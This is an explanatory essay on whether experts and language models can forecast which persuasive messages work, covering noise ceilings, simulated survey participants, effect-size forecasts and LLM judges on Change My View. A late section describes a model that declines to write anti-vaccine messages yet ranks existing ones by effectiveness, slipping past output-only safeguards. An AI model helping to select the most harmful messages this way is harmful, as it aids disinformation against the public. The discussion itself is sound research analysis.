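Suppose the true effects of a set of messages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and an experiment measures each effect with a standard error of 1 point. About 400 readers per message would give that standard error if their opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for things like party. The control group has sampling error too, but it shifts the estimated effects of all the messages on an issue by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order.

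Each measured effect *M* is the true effect *T* plus an error *E*. The errors are unrelated to the true effects, so the variances add:

Var(*M*) = Var(*T*) + Var(*E*) = 1 + 1 = 2.

Half the variation in the measurements is real, which means that their reliability is 0.5. A perfect forecaster predicts *T* for every message. Because *E* is unrelated to *T*, the covariance between *T* and *M* is simply Var(*T*), and their correlation is

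Var(*T*) / √(Var(*T*) × Var(*M*)) = √(Var(*T*) / Var(*M*)) = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

This is the noise ceiling. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives the same formula for items with different numbers of ratings. An imperfect forecaster's score shrinks in the same proportion, so forecasts that correlate with the true effects at 0.2 will correlate with the measured ones at only 0.2 × 0.71 = 0.14.

A formula from Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, converts these correlations into pairwise accuracy. If both variables follow bell curves, the share of pairs in the right order is

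0.5 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

*The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (Wuensch, 2015) illustrates the statistic with old data on height. Fathers' and sons' heights correlated at 0.40, so the taller of two fathers had the taller son 63% of the time. For the perfect forecaster, the formula gives 0.5 + arcsin(0.71)/π, which in degrees is 0.5 + 45/180, or 75%. The experiment puts the other quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, so a forecaster who knows the true order is marked wrong on them. The forecaster with a true correlation of 0.2 scores 54.5%.

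The ceiling depends heavily on how much the messages differ. The table keeps the standard error at 1 point. It includes the example above and standard deviations similar to those in the advert archive.

| Standard deviation of true effects (pp) | Noise ceiling | Perfect forecaster | True correlation of 0.5 | True correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 59.3% | 54.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 64.8% | 57.2% | 52.9% |
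| 1.0 | 0.71 | 75.0% | 61.5% | 54.5% |
| 1.4 | 0.81 | 80.3% | 63.3% | 55.2% |

Researchers can check an experiment's reliability by splitting the participants randomly in half and measuring every message's effect in each half. The correlation between the two sets of results is the reliability of an experiment half the size. Cumlin tried this with ratings of speech, films and music, and the formula predicted the correlation between halves well.

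Ceilings are often much higher for predicting opinions than for predicting changes in opinion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey averages from different societies, and the ceiling was 0.90. Societies differ a lot in their norms, whereas the effects of messages on the same issue may differ by a fraction of a point.

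### Which failures show poor judgement?

How poorly a score near 50% reflects on a forecaster depends on what a perfect forecaster would have scored. Broockman and colleagues' experiment had fewer than 400 observations per message, so a reasonable guess is that each message's estimated effect had a standard error of about 1 point. If the true effects of their 172 messages had a standard deviation of 1 point, a perfect forecaster would have scored about 75%, and the practitioners' near-chance forecasts reflect weak judgement. If the standard deviation was 0.3 points, a perfect forecaster would have scored only about 59%, and a practitioner whose forecasts correlated with the true effects at a respectable 0.5 would have scored under 55%.

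The larger figure seems more likely. Messages about smoking and assault weapons moved people by roughly two to four points in the experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. If the standard deviation of policy messages' effects is about half their average effect, as it is for adverts, it would be one or two points. Poor judgement is therefore the better explanation for the practitioners' results, though this conclusion relies on a rule of thumb from adverts about candidates.

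Dividing a forecaster's measured correlation by the noise ceiling estimates the true correlation. A measured correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.14 with a ceiling of 0.71, and 0.35 with a ceiling of 0.29. With 172 messages, the margin of error on a measured correlation is about 0.15 either way, and the division raises it to 0.21 with the higher ceiling and 0.52 with the lower one. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve this problem, because they would all be predicting the same 172 noisy results.

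The climate study is more ambiguous. With about ten readers per article, the standard error was roughly 0.3 standard deviations. If the articles' true effects varied by 0.1 standard deviations, a perfect forecaster would have ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly.

But a low ceiling doesn't explain every low score. Cumlin examined a program that predicts how people rate the quality of recorded speech. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.87 overall, close to the ceiling of 0.95. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39. The ceiling for those clips was also lower, at 0.70, but the program reached just over half of it, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the low correlation.

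Noise in the measurements of single messages can't explain some mistakes. The public expected too much of campaign messages, and an average over 172 messages is precise enough to show it. Noise also doesn't explain the climate sceptics' mistaken forecast of a backfire, because hundreds of people read the articles. A forecaster's answers can also be inconsistent. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) found that language models asked which of two messages was more persuasive strongly favoured whichever came second. Swapping the order doesn't change which message is better, so this is an error however noisy the outcomes are.

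Disagreement between forecasters also limits how accurate they can be, and measuring it doesn't require an experiment. If forecasters' predictions correlate with one another at *c* on average, their average correlation with the true effects can't be higher than √*c*. Otherwise, the average forecast of a large enough crowd would have a correlation above 1 with the truth, which is impossible. If practitioners' forecasts correlated at 0.1, the typical practitioner's correlation with the true effects could not exceed 0.32, which means ranking about 60% of pairs correctly even with perfect measurements. The practitioners did disagree, so researchers could use the size of their disagreement to set an upper limit on their skill without worrying about the noise ceiling.

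### Why the better message changes

Larger experiments reduce sampling error, but they don't help if a message's true effect depends on who reads it and when. Suppose message A moves liberals by 4 points and conservatives by none, while message B does the reverse. If the audience has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, both messages have an average effect of 2 points, so there is no difference between them to predict. Otherwise one message is more persuasive, and a forecaster has to know the mix of the audience to predict which.

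Experiments suggest that AI-written messages differ in how persuasive they are. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people found messages that matched their political ideology somewhat more persuasive and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. The effect was modest. Someone one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician who used the liberal message instead of the conservative one.

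Forecasters can also predict the effects of messages more accurately for one audience than for another. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, their predictions were more accurate for Republicans than for Democrats, partly because they expected the messages to influence Democrats, but the messages had little effect on them. Prediction is still difficult within a single audience. When Hewitt and colleagues repeated their analysis for men, women and supporters of different parties, they found that in every group the adverts' effects differed by small amounts and the features that predicted success were inconsistent.

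The date matters because people see a message alongside everything else in the news. For example, an advert about a candidate's record may be more useful just after an opponent has attacked that record. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a possible case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One message had seemed to increase people's willingness to take precautions more than a standard message did, but when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later, the advantage was no longer significant. A single repeat can't show whether people's views had hardened in the meantime or the first result was a fluke.

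Changes over time lower the best possible score further. If messages' true effects in June correlate with their true effects in October at 0.7, predictions that match the June effects perfectly will correlate with the results of an October experiment at only 0.7 × 0.71, or about 0.5. Those predictions would order two thirds of the pairs correctly instead of three quarters.

### Why experience doesn't help much

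Small and changing differences also make it hard to learn from test results. A consultant whose forecasts correlate with the true effects at 0.2 would pick the winner in 54.5% of tests when the ceiling is 0.71. The consultant would need nearly a thousand separate comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that this record was better than guessing.

Learning from election results takes even longer. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculate that it would take decades, even in the best case, to find out whether statistical forecasts of American presidential elections are more accurate than pundits guessing at random.

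Experiments provide much better feedback, but their findings can go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest that if a campaign had tested hundreds of adverts in 2018 and worked out which features went with success, much of that knowledge would have been of little use in 2020.

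## Can a language model forecast the result of a persuasion experiment?

Campaign consultants have little feedback to learn from, whereas a large language model is trained on polls, arguments, news and reports of past experiments, and can make thousands of forecasts in an afternoon. Researchers have compared such forecasts with the results of real experiments and often found them to be good. But most of the evidence is about telling strong treatments from weak ones, which is easier than choosing among fifty similar drafts.

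### How to run an experiment on simulated people

The most common method copies a survey experiment, with a language model answering in place of the participants. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) credits Argyle and colleagues with popularising these simulated participants, called "silicon samples".

The researcher writes descriptions of people, such as a 52-year-old Republican nurse from Ohio, in proportions that match the population. The model reads one description, a message and a survey question, and predicts that person's answer. It also predicts answers for the control condition, in which the person reads an irrelevant text or none. The researcher then subtracts the average control answer from the average answer in the message condition, as in a real experiment.

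Suppose three simulated people rate a policy at 30, 55 and 80 without a message, and at 38, 61 and 81 with it. The average rises from 55 to 60, so the forecast effect is 5 percentage points. If a real experiment then finds an effect of 2 points, the forecast had the right direction but was 3 points too high.

Simulation has one advantage over a real experiment. Experimenters need two groups because a real participant can't both read a message and not read it, and those groups can differ by chance. A model can start afresh with each prompt, so the same simulated person can answer in both conditions, which removes those differences.

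A larger simulated sample gives a better estimate of what the model predicts but, unlike a larger sample of real people, it doesn't give a better estimate of what the public thinks. If the real effect is 2 points, a simulation of a million people could still produce an estimate of 5 points with a tiny margin of error.

### Seventy experiments with real people

The most relevant test is a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered their plans for every experiment. Ashokkumar and colleagues then used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate the participants.

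The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper that preceded the *Nature* article. The working paper used a slightly different archive of 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

GPT-4 may have read about some of these experiments in its training data and remembered the results instead of predicting them. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was still high, at 0.90 in the working paper. These were different experiments and may have been easier to predict, so the slight rise doesn't show that GPT-4 does better when it can't have seen the answers. But the high correlation makes memory a poor explanation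 for the overall result. Predictions from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also correlated strongly with the results.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Pooled forecasts are usually more accurate than individual ones, so GPT-4 probably did better than a typical person would have done alone. In a commentary on the study, Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology's economics school, notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. The model and the people must therefore make partly different mistakes.

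The researchers also assembled 15 megastudies, large experiments that each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with these effects than with those in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Megastudies are closer than the main archive to the problem a campaign faces, because the interventions in a megastudy are usually meant to change the same thing.

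### Why a high correlation may not help to choose a message

A forecaster who can't tell a good message from a bad one could still reach a correlation of 0.85. The main archive covers many different topics and treatments, so a forecaster can get a high correlation just by knowing which experiments will have large effects. In this invented example, three messages are about an obscure local tax and three are about abortion.

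| Message | Issue | Actual effect (pp) | Forecast (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Local tax | 7 | 16 |
| B | Local tax | 8 | 15 |
| C | Local tax | 9 | 14 |
| D | Abortion | 1 | 4 |
| E | Abortion | 2 | 3 |
| F | Abortion | 3 | 2 |

The forecaster correctly predicts that people change their minds more easily about issues they have barely thought about. That is enough to produce a correlation of 0.92 between its forecasts and the actual results across the six messages. But it ranks the messages within each issue in reverse order, so a campaign about the local tax that relied on these forecasts would choose its least persuasive message.

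More generally, suppose a forecaster predicts the average effect of each experiment perfectly and gives every message in that experiment the same forecast. If *B* is the variance of the averages between experiments and *W* is the variance of the effects within them, the correlation across all the messages is

√(*B* / (*B* + *W*)).

This equals 0.85 when the standard deviation between experiments is about 1.6 times the standard deviation within them. A forecaster who can't distinguish between messages could therefore match GPT-4's score on an archive with that ratio.

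Pairwise accuracy has the same problem. If forecasts and effects follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.85 means ordering about 82% of pairs correctly. But the *Nature* archive averages fewer than seven effects per experiment. If they were spread evenly, only about 1% of all possible pairs would come from the same experiment. Only these pairs resemble a choice between drafts, and GPT-4 could get all of them wrong without noticeably lowering its score.

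This arithmetic shows that the overall correlation isn't enough to determine whether GPT-4 is good or bad at choosing messages. The weaker correlations in the megastudies are what we'd expect if much of GPT-4's success came from knowing which topics and treatments have large effects, but they could also reflect a lower noise ceiling.

Language models can forecast results well within a single study when its conditions differ in substance. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive others. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the measured effects at 0.89, and the experts' pooled forecasts at 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was only 0.07. But forecasting how different emotions affect the way people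 see men and women is not much like forecasting which of two arguments for legalising marijuana will be more persuasive.

People's pooled forecasts matched GPT-4's on the *Nature* archive, but individual people barely beat chance when Broockman and colleagues asked them about campaign messages. So forecasters can predict the archive well and still have very little ability to rank real political messages. The comparison is imperfect because pooling might have improved the forecasts of campaign messages too. Still, a campaign should check that GPT-4 can rank messages on one issue before trusting it to choose between them.

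### Why the predicted effects are too large

According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. That makes it more like Ada than Ben in the earlier example, because Ada ranked messages well but overestimated their effects.

The exaggeration varies in size, so halving every forecast would not reliably correct it. In Park and colleagues' simulations, the median exaggeration was a factor of 4.9. A simulated effect of 10 points would mean a real effect of 5 points if halved, but only about 2 if divided by 4.9. Correcting a simulation therefore requires results from real experiments similar to the one being predicted.

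Part of the problem may be that simulated people are too alike. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, studies consistently find that simulated samples vary too little and turn social groups into caricatures. Too little variation can inflate effects expressed in standard deviations. For example, a model might correctly predict that a message will move opinion by 3 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points among real people but only 12.5 among simulated ones, the predicted effect is 0.24 standard deviations, twice the real effect of 0.12.

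That can't explain exaggeration in raw points. Another possible reason for the exaggeration is that a simulated respondent always processes the whole message, whereas a real participant may only skim it. A researcher could test this by checking whether the exaggeration is smaller when there is evidence that participants read the message.

### Who will change their mind?

Campaigns also want to know which voters a message will persuade, and models have been worse at predicting this. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on using language models to conduct interviews, describes a test in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an average difference, such as a message increasing support for a policy by 3 points, while an interaction is a difference between effects, such as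 the message working better on young people than on old people.

In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey experiment about how accurate people think information is. They turned each participant's record into a prompt and analysed the models' answers in the same way as the participants' answers. The models got the direction of several effects right, but the sizes of the effects and how they varied between people depended on the model, so researchers using different models could have reached different conclusions.

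In the *Nature* study, GPT-4's forecasts were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. This is compatible with the earlier finding that it predicted differences between groups poorly. If a message moves men by 5.2 points and women by 4.8, a forecast of 5 for both is only 0.2 points off for each group but doesn't show which group to target.

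Bickley warns that simulations may also be less reliable for marginalised communities, emerging issues and fast-moving events, which the training data may not cover well. Fast-moving events matter a lot to campaigns. A model whose training data ended in spring has no information about how voters feel about a scandal in October unless the prompt includes it, and to include it the campaign would already need to know the public mood it is trying to measure.

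### A realistic simulation can still get the effect wrong

A campaign can't check a simulated effect without running the experiment it hoped to avoid. Li and Ji show that checking the simulated *answers* instead, for instance against an existing poll, can be very misleading. They used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment testing 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to act.

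The models' predictions of individual answers were off by a lot, 24 to 26 points on a 0 to 100 scale, but simple regressions were nearly as bad, at 23 to 24. The gap was wider for the average effect of an intervention, where the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to real participants' answers, while the models had only their existing training. But an error of 9 points is larger than the effect of a typical AI-written text, so these simulations would have been of little use for judging one.

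Li and Ji then imitated a researcher who has no experimental results and has to choose a prompt by how realistic the simulated answers are. They compared prompts using only people from the control group. The prompt they selected included answers from similar respondents. It made the simulated answers more realistic for all three models, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases (three outcomes for each of three models). Claude's average error for the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

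Another prompt asked the models to work out each answer using a psychological theory that links people's values, beliefs and norms. It improved the predicted effects in eight of the nine cases and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points. The models' answers weren't consistently more realistic, though, so a researcher checking only for realism could easily have rejected the prompt.

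Unrealistic simulated answers can still give an accurate effect, because subtracting one condition's average from the other's removes any error they share. If the true averages are 70 and 73, a simulation that gives 50 and 53 is 20 points too low in both conditions but still gives the correct effect of 3 points.

Li and Ji also rewrote some of the climate interventions to test whether the simulated people responded to the messages' arguments. When they reversed the persuasive force of a message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell by about 4.5 points and its predicted effect on policy support fell by 3.7, as hoped, but its predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3. When they removed the message's persuasive force instead of reversing it, the predicted effect on action rose by 3.5 points.

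The models seem to exaggerate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Belief and action correlated at only 0.11 among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation and 0.75 when it reasoned with the psychological theory. A campaign that wants donations or votes should therefore be especially sceptical of simulated results. These were small, cheap models that were already far from the best when the study appeared. Larger ones may make smaller errors, but the realism of their simulations could still be a poor test of how well they predict.

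Even a model that knows a great deal about someone may not reproduce that person's views. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a recent study's finding that "digital twins", simulations of particular individuals, don't yet replicate the opinions of the people they imitate. An average over many twins may still be accurate, unless the twins share the same errors.

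Training a model on real responses can improve its simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to fine-tune existing models, or train them further. In experiments that the best fine-tuned model had never seen, the pattern of its answers was 36% closer to the human pattern than before fine-tuning, according to the version of the paper published in conference proceedings. The gain was 71% when the model had trained on some conditions of an experiment and had to predict the others. This second task is similar to predicting how a campaign's new message will perform after the campaign has tested ten others on the same issue.

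This is good evidence that a model can learn something from past experiments. But the score measures how closely the distributions of answers match, which is a form of realism, so Li and Ji's warning applies to it too. A model can match the answers in every condition more closely without better estimating the difference between conditions.

### Asking for the effect directly

A researcher can also ask the model directly how large the effect will be, without simulating participants. This may work better. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites research by Meister and colleagues in which models described the distribution of a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated it.

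In an early test, researchers described published field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, to GPT-4 and asked it directly to choose the most likely outcome of each. *The AI interviewer* reports that GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time across 276 experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* gives the number of experiments as 319 and adds that GPT-4 was less accurate on studies about gender and on those outside Western countries.

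The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right. If 70% of published experiments find that an intervention worked, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 70% of the time. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the papers.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) deals with both problems and uses much newer models. Vivalt gave six models the registered plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. For example, the models had to predict how much a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. The results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web.

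The table compares forecasts of 862 effects from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. It shows the average squared error (lower is better), with effects measured in standard deviations.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
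| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

All the models beat both simple rules, unlike the academics predicting climate interventions. The newer models did better than GPT-5.1 but differed little from one another. Some of the models' remaining error came from sampling error in the trial results. In the trials where Vivalt could estimate it, sampling error accounted for almost two fifths of GPT-6 Astra's squared error.

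GPT-6 Astra's predicted effect sizes were also much more realistic than GPT-4's were in the survey experiments. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was 1 point higher, the reported effect was 0.86 points higher on average. If its forecasts had been double the reported effects, the figure would have been 0.5. The improvement might come from better models, from asking directly or from the kind of trial. The study can't separate these explanations, but researchers could by asking the same new model both to simulate an experiment and to predict its effect.

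Vivalt also asked the models for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but GPT-5.1's did so only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect was to predict. A campaign could use the widths to decide which messages to test on real people.

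For persuasion, however, the errors are still large. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 1.3 points on a 0 to 100 scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a message that moves people by 2 points from one that moves them by 10. But the true effects of the campaign adverts in the archive that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 1.4 points, so an error of 1.3 points could easily put two adverts in the wrong order.

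It would do so only if the errors differed between the two adverts. But beating the average of the other papers doesn't show that a model can rank similar messages. That average gives every effect in a paper the same forecast, so a model could beat it just by predicting which papers would report large effects. Differences between economic trials and persuasion experiments could also matter. Plans for economic trials describe the treatment, participants and outcome in detail, and Vivalt found that models tended to forecast studies with longer descriptions more accurately. Two versions of a political message may differ by only one sentence.

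### Choosing the most harmful message

A forecaster can help someone spread false or dangerous messages as easily as useful ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley explains that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages but still help someone work out which existing ones would be most effective.

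Safeguards that check only for harmful text in a model's replies would miss this, because a list of predicted effects contains no harmful text. A developer could train a model to refuse requests for these predictions, but a public health agency responding to vaccine rumours has a legitimate need to know which ones are doing the most damage. The strong results from open-weight models make the problem harder, because developers can't monitor how people use downloaded models.

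The forecaster also doesn't have to be very good. The formula for the gain from picking the best of five messages also works for the best of 100, with 2.5 in place of 1.16. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the messages' actual effects, and those effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the gain is half a point. That is a 25% improvement if a typical message moves people by 2 points. The same forecaster would order only 56% of pairs correctly. People would find it tedious to read and rank 100 messages for such a small gain, but a model can do it in minutes.

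## Can a model judge whether one argument, including its own, will change a mind?

Language models can often predict which of several quite different experiments will find a large effect. But someone choosing between two drafts needs a model to compare the texts themselves and predict which will change more minds. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. LLM judges already score essays, search results and chatbot replies, but they have a weak record of predicting whether an argument will change someone's mind. They do better at the separate task of matching people's opinions about which argument is stronger.

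### Anthropic's attempt to automate its own test

In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic asked people to rate a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour and rate it again. Most of the claims were about subjects few people have firm views on, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Anthropic then tried using language models in place of people and measured how far each argument shifted the models' views. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human results.

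Anthropic suggested three causes. Models may favour their own arguments over human ones, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social reasoning the task requires. A model that overrated all its own arguments by the same amount could still rank them correctly against one another. One that agreed with everything would give every argument nearly the same score, making them hard to rank. A model with weak social reasoning would rank arguments in the wrong order even without any bias.

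There is a fourth possibility, which is that the human results were too noisy for anyone to predict. Only three people read each argument. Most of them moved by one point or not at all, so suppose that individual shifts had a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three shifts then has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58. If the arguments' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the noise ceiling would be

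√(0.25² / (0.25² + 0.58²)) ≈ 0.40.

Even a perfect judge would then have ordered only about 63% of pairs correctly. The real spread of the effects may have been larger or smaller, so Anthropic's result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the models. The models also dated from early 2024.

### Did the reply change the poster's mind?

Reddit's forum Change My View provides many more examples. People post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a delta, the Greek letter that stands for change. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and paired each with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post. This gave 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts.

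Eight models, among them GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, played the part of the original poster. Each model read one reply at a time and decided whether it had changed "its" view. The researchers compared these decisions with the real posters' using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

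A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Half the replies had earned a delta, so a model answering at random would agree with the posters half the time, no matter how often it said yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 58.9% of the time, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, was right about 54% of the time, for a kappa of 0.079.

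Each model got between 41.1% and 46.1% of its judgements wrong, but the models made different kinds of mistake. Three were resistant, and most of their mistakes were rejecting replies that had persuaded the poster. Four were receptive, and most of their mistakes were accepting replies that hadn't. One made both errors equally often. The table shows the most extreme model of each kind and the balanced one, with the error rates recalculated as shares of the successful and unsuccessful replies.

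| Model | Said the reply changed its view | Successful replies it rejected | Unsuccessful replies it accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | 62% | 27% | 55.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50% | 43% | 44% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 16% | 75% | 54.4% |

These three models are about equally good at telling successful replies from unsuccessful ones. If their underlying judgements follow bell curves, each would rank a successful reply above an unsuccessful one in about 59% of pairs, and they differ mainly in how readily they predict success. On the same assumption, GPT-5.5 would rank at least 62% of pairs correctly. A model that predicts success too often may therefore still be of some use for comparing two drafts, though not for estimating how many drafts will work.

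The wording of the prompt can also change how often a model answers yes. Chen, Chen and Li repeated the test with the models as outside observers, predicting whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight answered yes less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of yes answers fell from 80% to 20%, and its two answers about the same reply matched only 41% of the time. Its accuracy barely changed, from 54.4% to 53.2%. The researchers suggest that a model playing the poster tends to agree with an argument addressed directly to it, which resembles the excessive agreement that Anthropic suspected.

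Other tests on the same forum give similar results. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* had five models score each reply separately from 1 to 10, to avoid models' bias towards whichever reply comes second. The higher-scoring reply had earned the delta in 53.8% to 56.7% of pairs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right in 55.5% of pairs, slightly less often than Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Accuracy improved when the models first analysed each message for six persuasion strategies, such as attacks on someone's reputation.

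Researchers can still use direct comparisons when a judge favours a text for its place in the order, because they can estimate that bias. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, ask a judge how two texts differ and which is stronger on each quality it mentions. They model the chance that the judge picks the first text as σ(Δ + β), where Δ is the real difference between the texts, β is the advantage of coming first, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If two texts are equally good and β is 0.5, the judge picks the first one 62% of the time. Fitting the model to many comparisons separates β from the texts' own scores. On Change My View, the qualities found this way predicted success about as well as established methods did.

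In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) set a harder task. They cut discussions off partway and asked two versions of Llama 3 how likely the poster was to change their mind. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a change of mind, 0 for none). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The larger Llama scored 0.312. After the researchers used some of the data to rescale its forecasts, it scored 0.238, still slightly worse than the roughly 0.231 from always forecasting the average success rate.

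### How good could a judge of these replies be?

A delta records one person's reaction on one occasion. The poster may have been tired or already read the same point in another reply. If the better reply in a typical pair would win only 65% of the time with posters of the same kind, a perfect judge would score 65%, and GPT-5.5's result would look respectable. Nobody knows the true figure, because nobody can show the same replies to the same poster again. Chen, Chen and Li also didn't ask other people to judge the replies, so we can't compare the models' scores with a human score.

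The labels contain mistakes too. An "unsuccessful" reply may have changed the poster's mind after a few more messages, or shifted it a little without earning a delta. These errors make judges look worse than they are. But the forum's discussions have been public for about a decade, so the models may have memorized some of the outcomes in training, which would make them look better.

Taking a vote among several models may not help much. In Chen, Chen and Li's data, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest of these values was higher than the kappa between any model and the posters. This suggests that the models share many mistakes, which a vote wouldn't remove.

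### What sways people and what sways models

To look for the source of these mistakes, Chen, Chen and Li measured features of the posts and replies and tested which ones went with a change of mind, first for the posters and then for the models. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the feature went with more persuasion and a value below 1 means it went with less.

| Feature | Posters | Models |
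|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply includes a link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reply says "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Original post says "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

Long replies with links do well with both people and models. They differ most clearly on novelty. Posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used words that their own post hadn't, whereas the models judged replies more persuasive when they stayed close to the post. A campaign that used such a model to choose between drafts might therefore reject the one with a new idea.

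The study also describes models as more responsive than people to formatting such as bullet points, but the evidence for this is poor. The odds ratios are almost identical, at 1.06 for people and 1.05 for models. The result for models was statistically significant and the result for people fell just short of significance, which is unsurprising because the analysis of models pooled the judgements of all eight.

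Models and posters also differed on emotional appeals. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average. About 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the human figure could easily be off by ten points. Replies that combined logic, emotion and the writer's credibility were much more common. They persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models, so the models overestimated how persuasive the most elaborate arguments were. Models and people agreed about equally well whether the post was about a fact, a value or a policy.

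These features may not themselves cause persuasion, since people who write long replies with links may also have better arguments. Still, the figures show that editing a message to raise its score from an LLM judge could make it less persuasive to human readers, for instance by removing unfamiliar material.

### Reading the outcome instead of predicting it

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports far better agreement with people who changed their minds. The benchmark tests how well language models persuade simulated people, with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge. To check the judge, the researchers had it score real Change My View discussions for how far the poster's attitude had shifted. Given a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful discussion, the judge scores the successful one higher 96% of the time.

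But the judge's instructions require it to base this score on the poster's own responses. A poster who has changed their mind usually says so, and the judge only has to detect that. This is useful for scoring a finished conversation, but it isn't evidence that the judge could have predicted the outcome from the argument.

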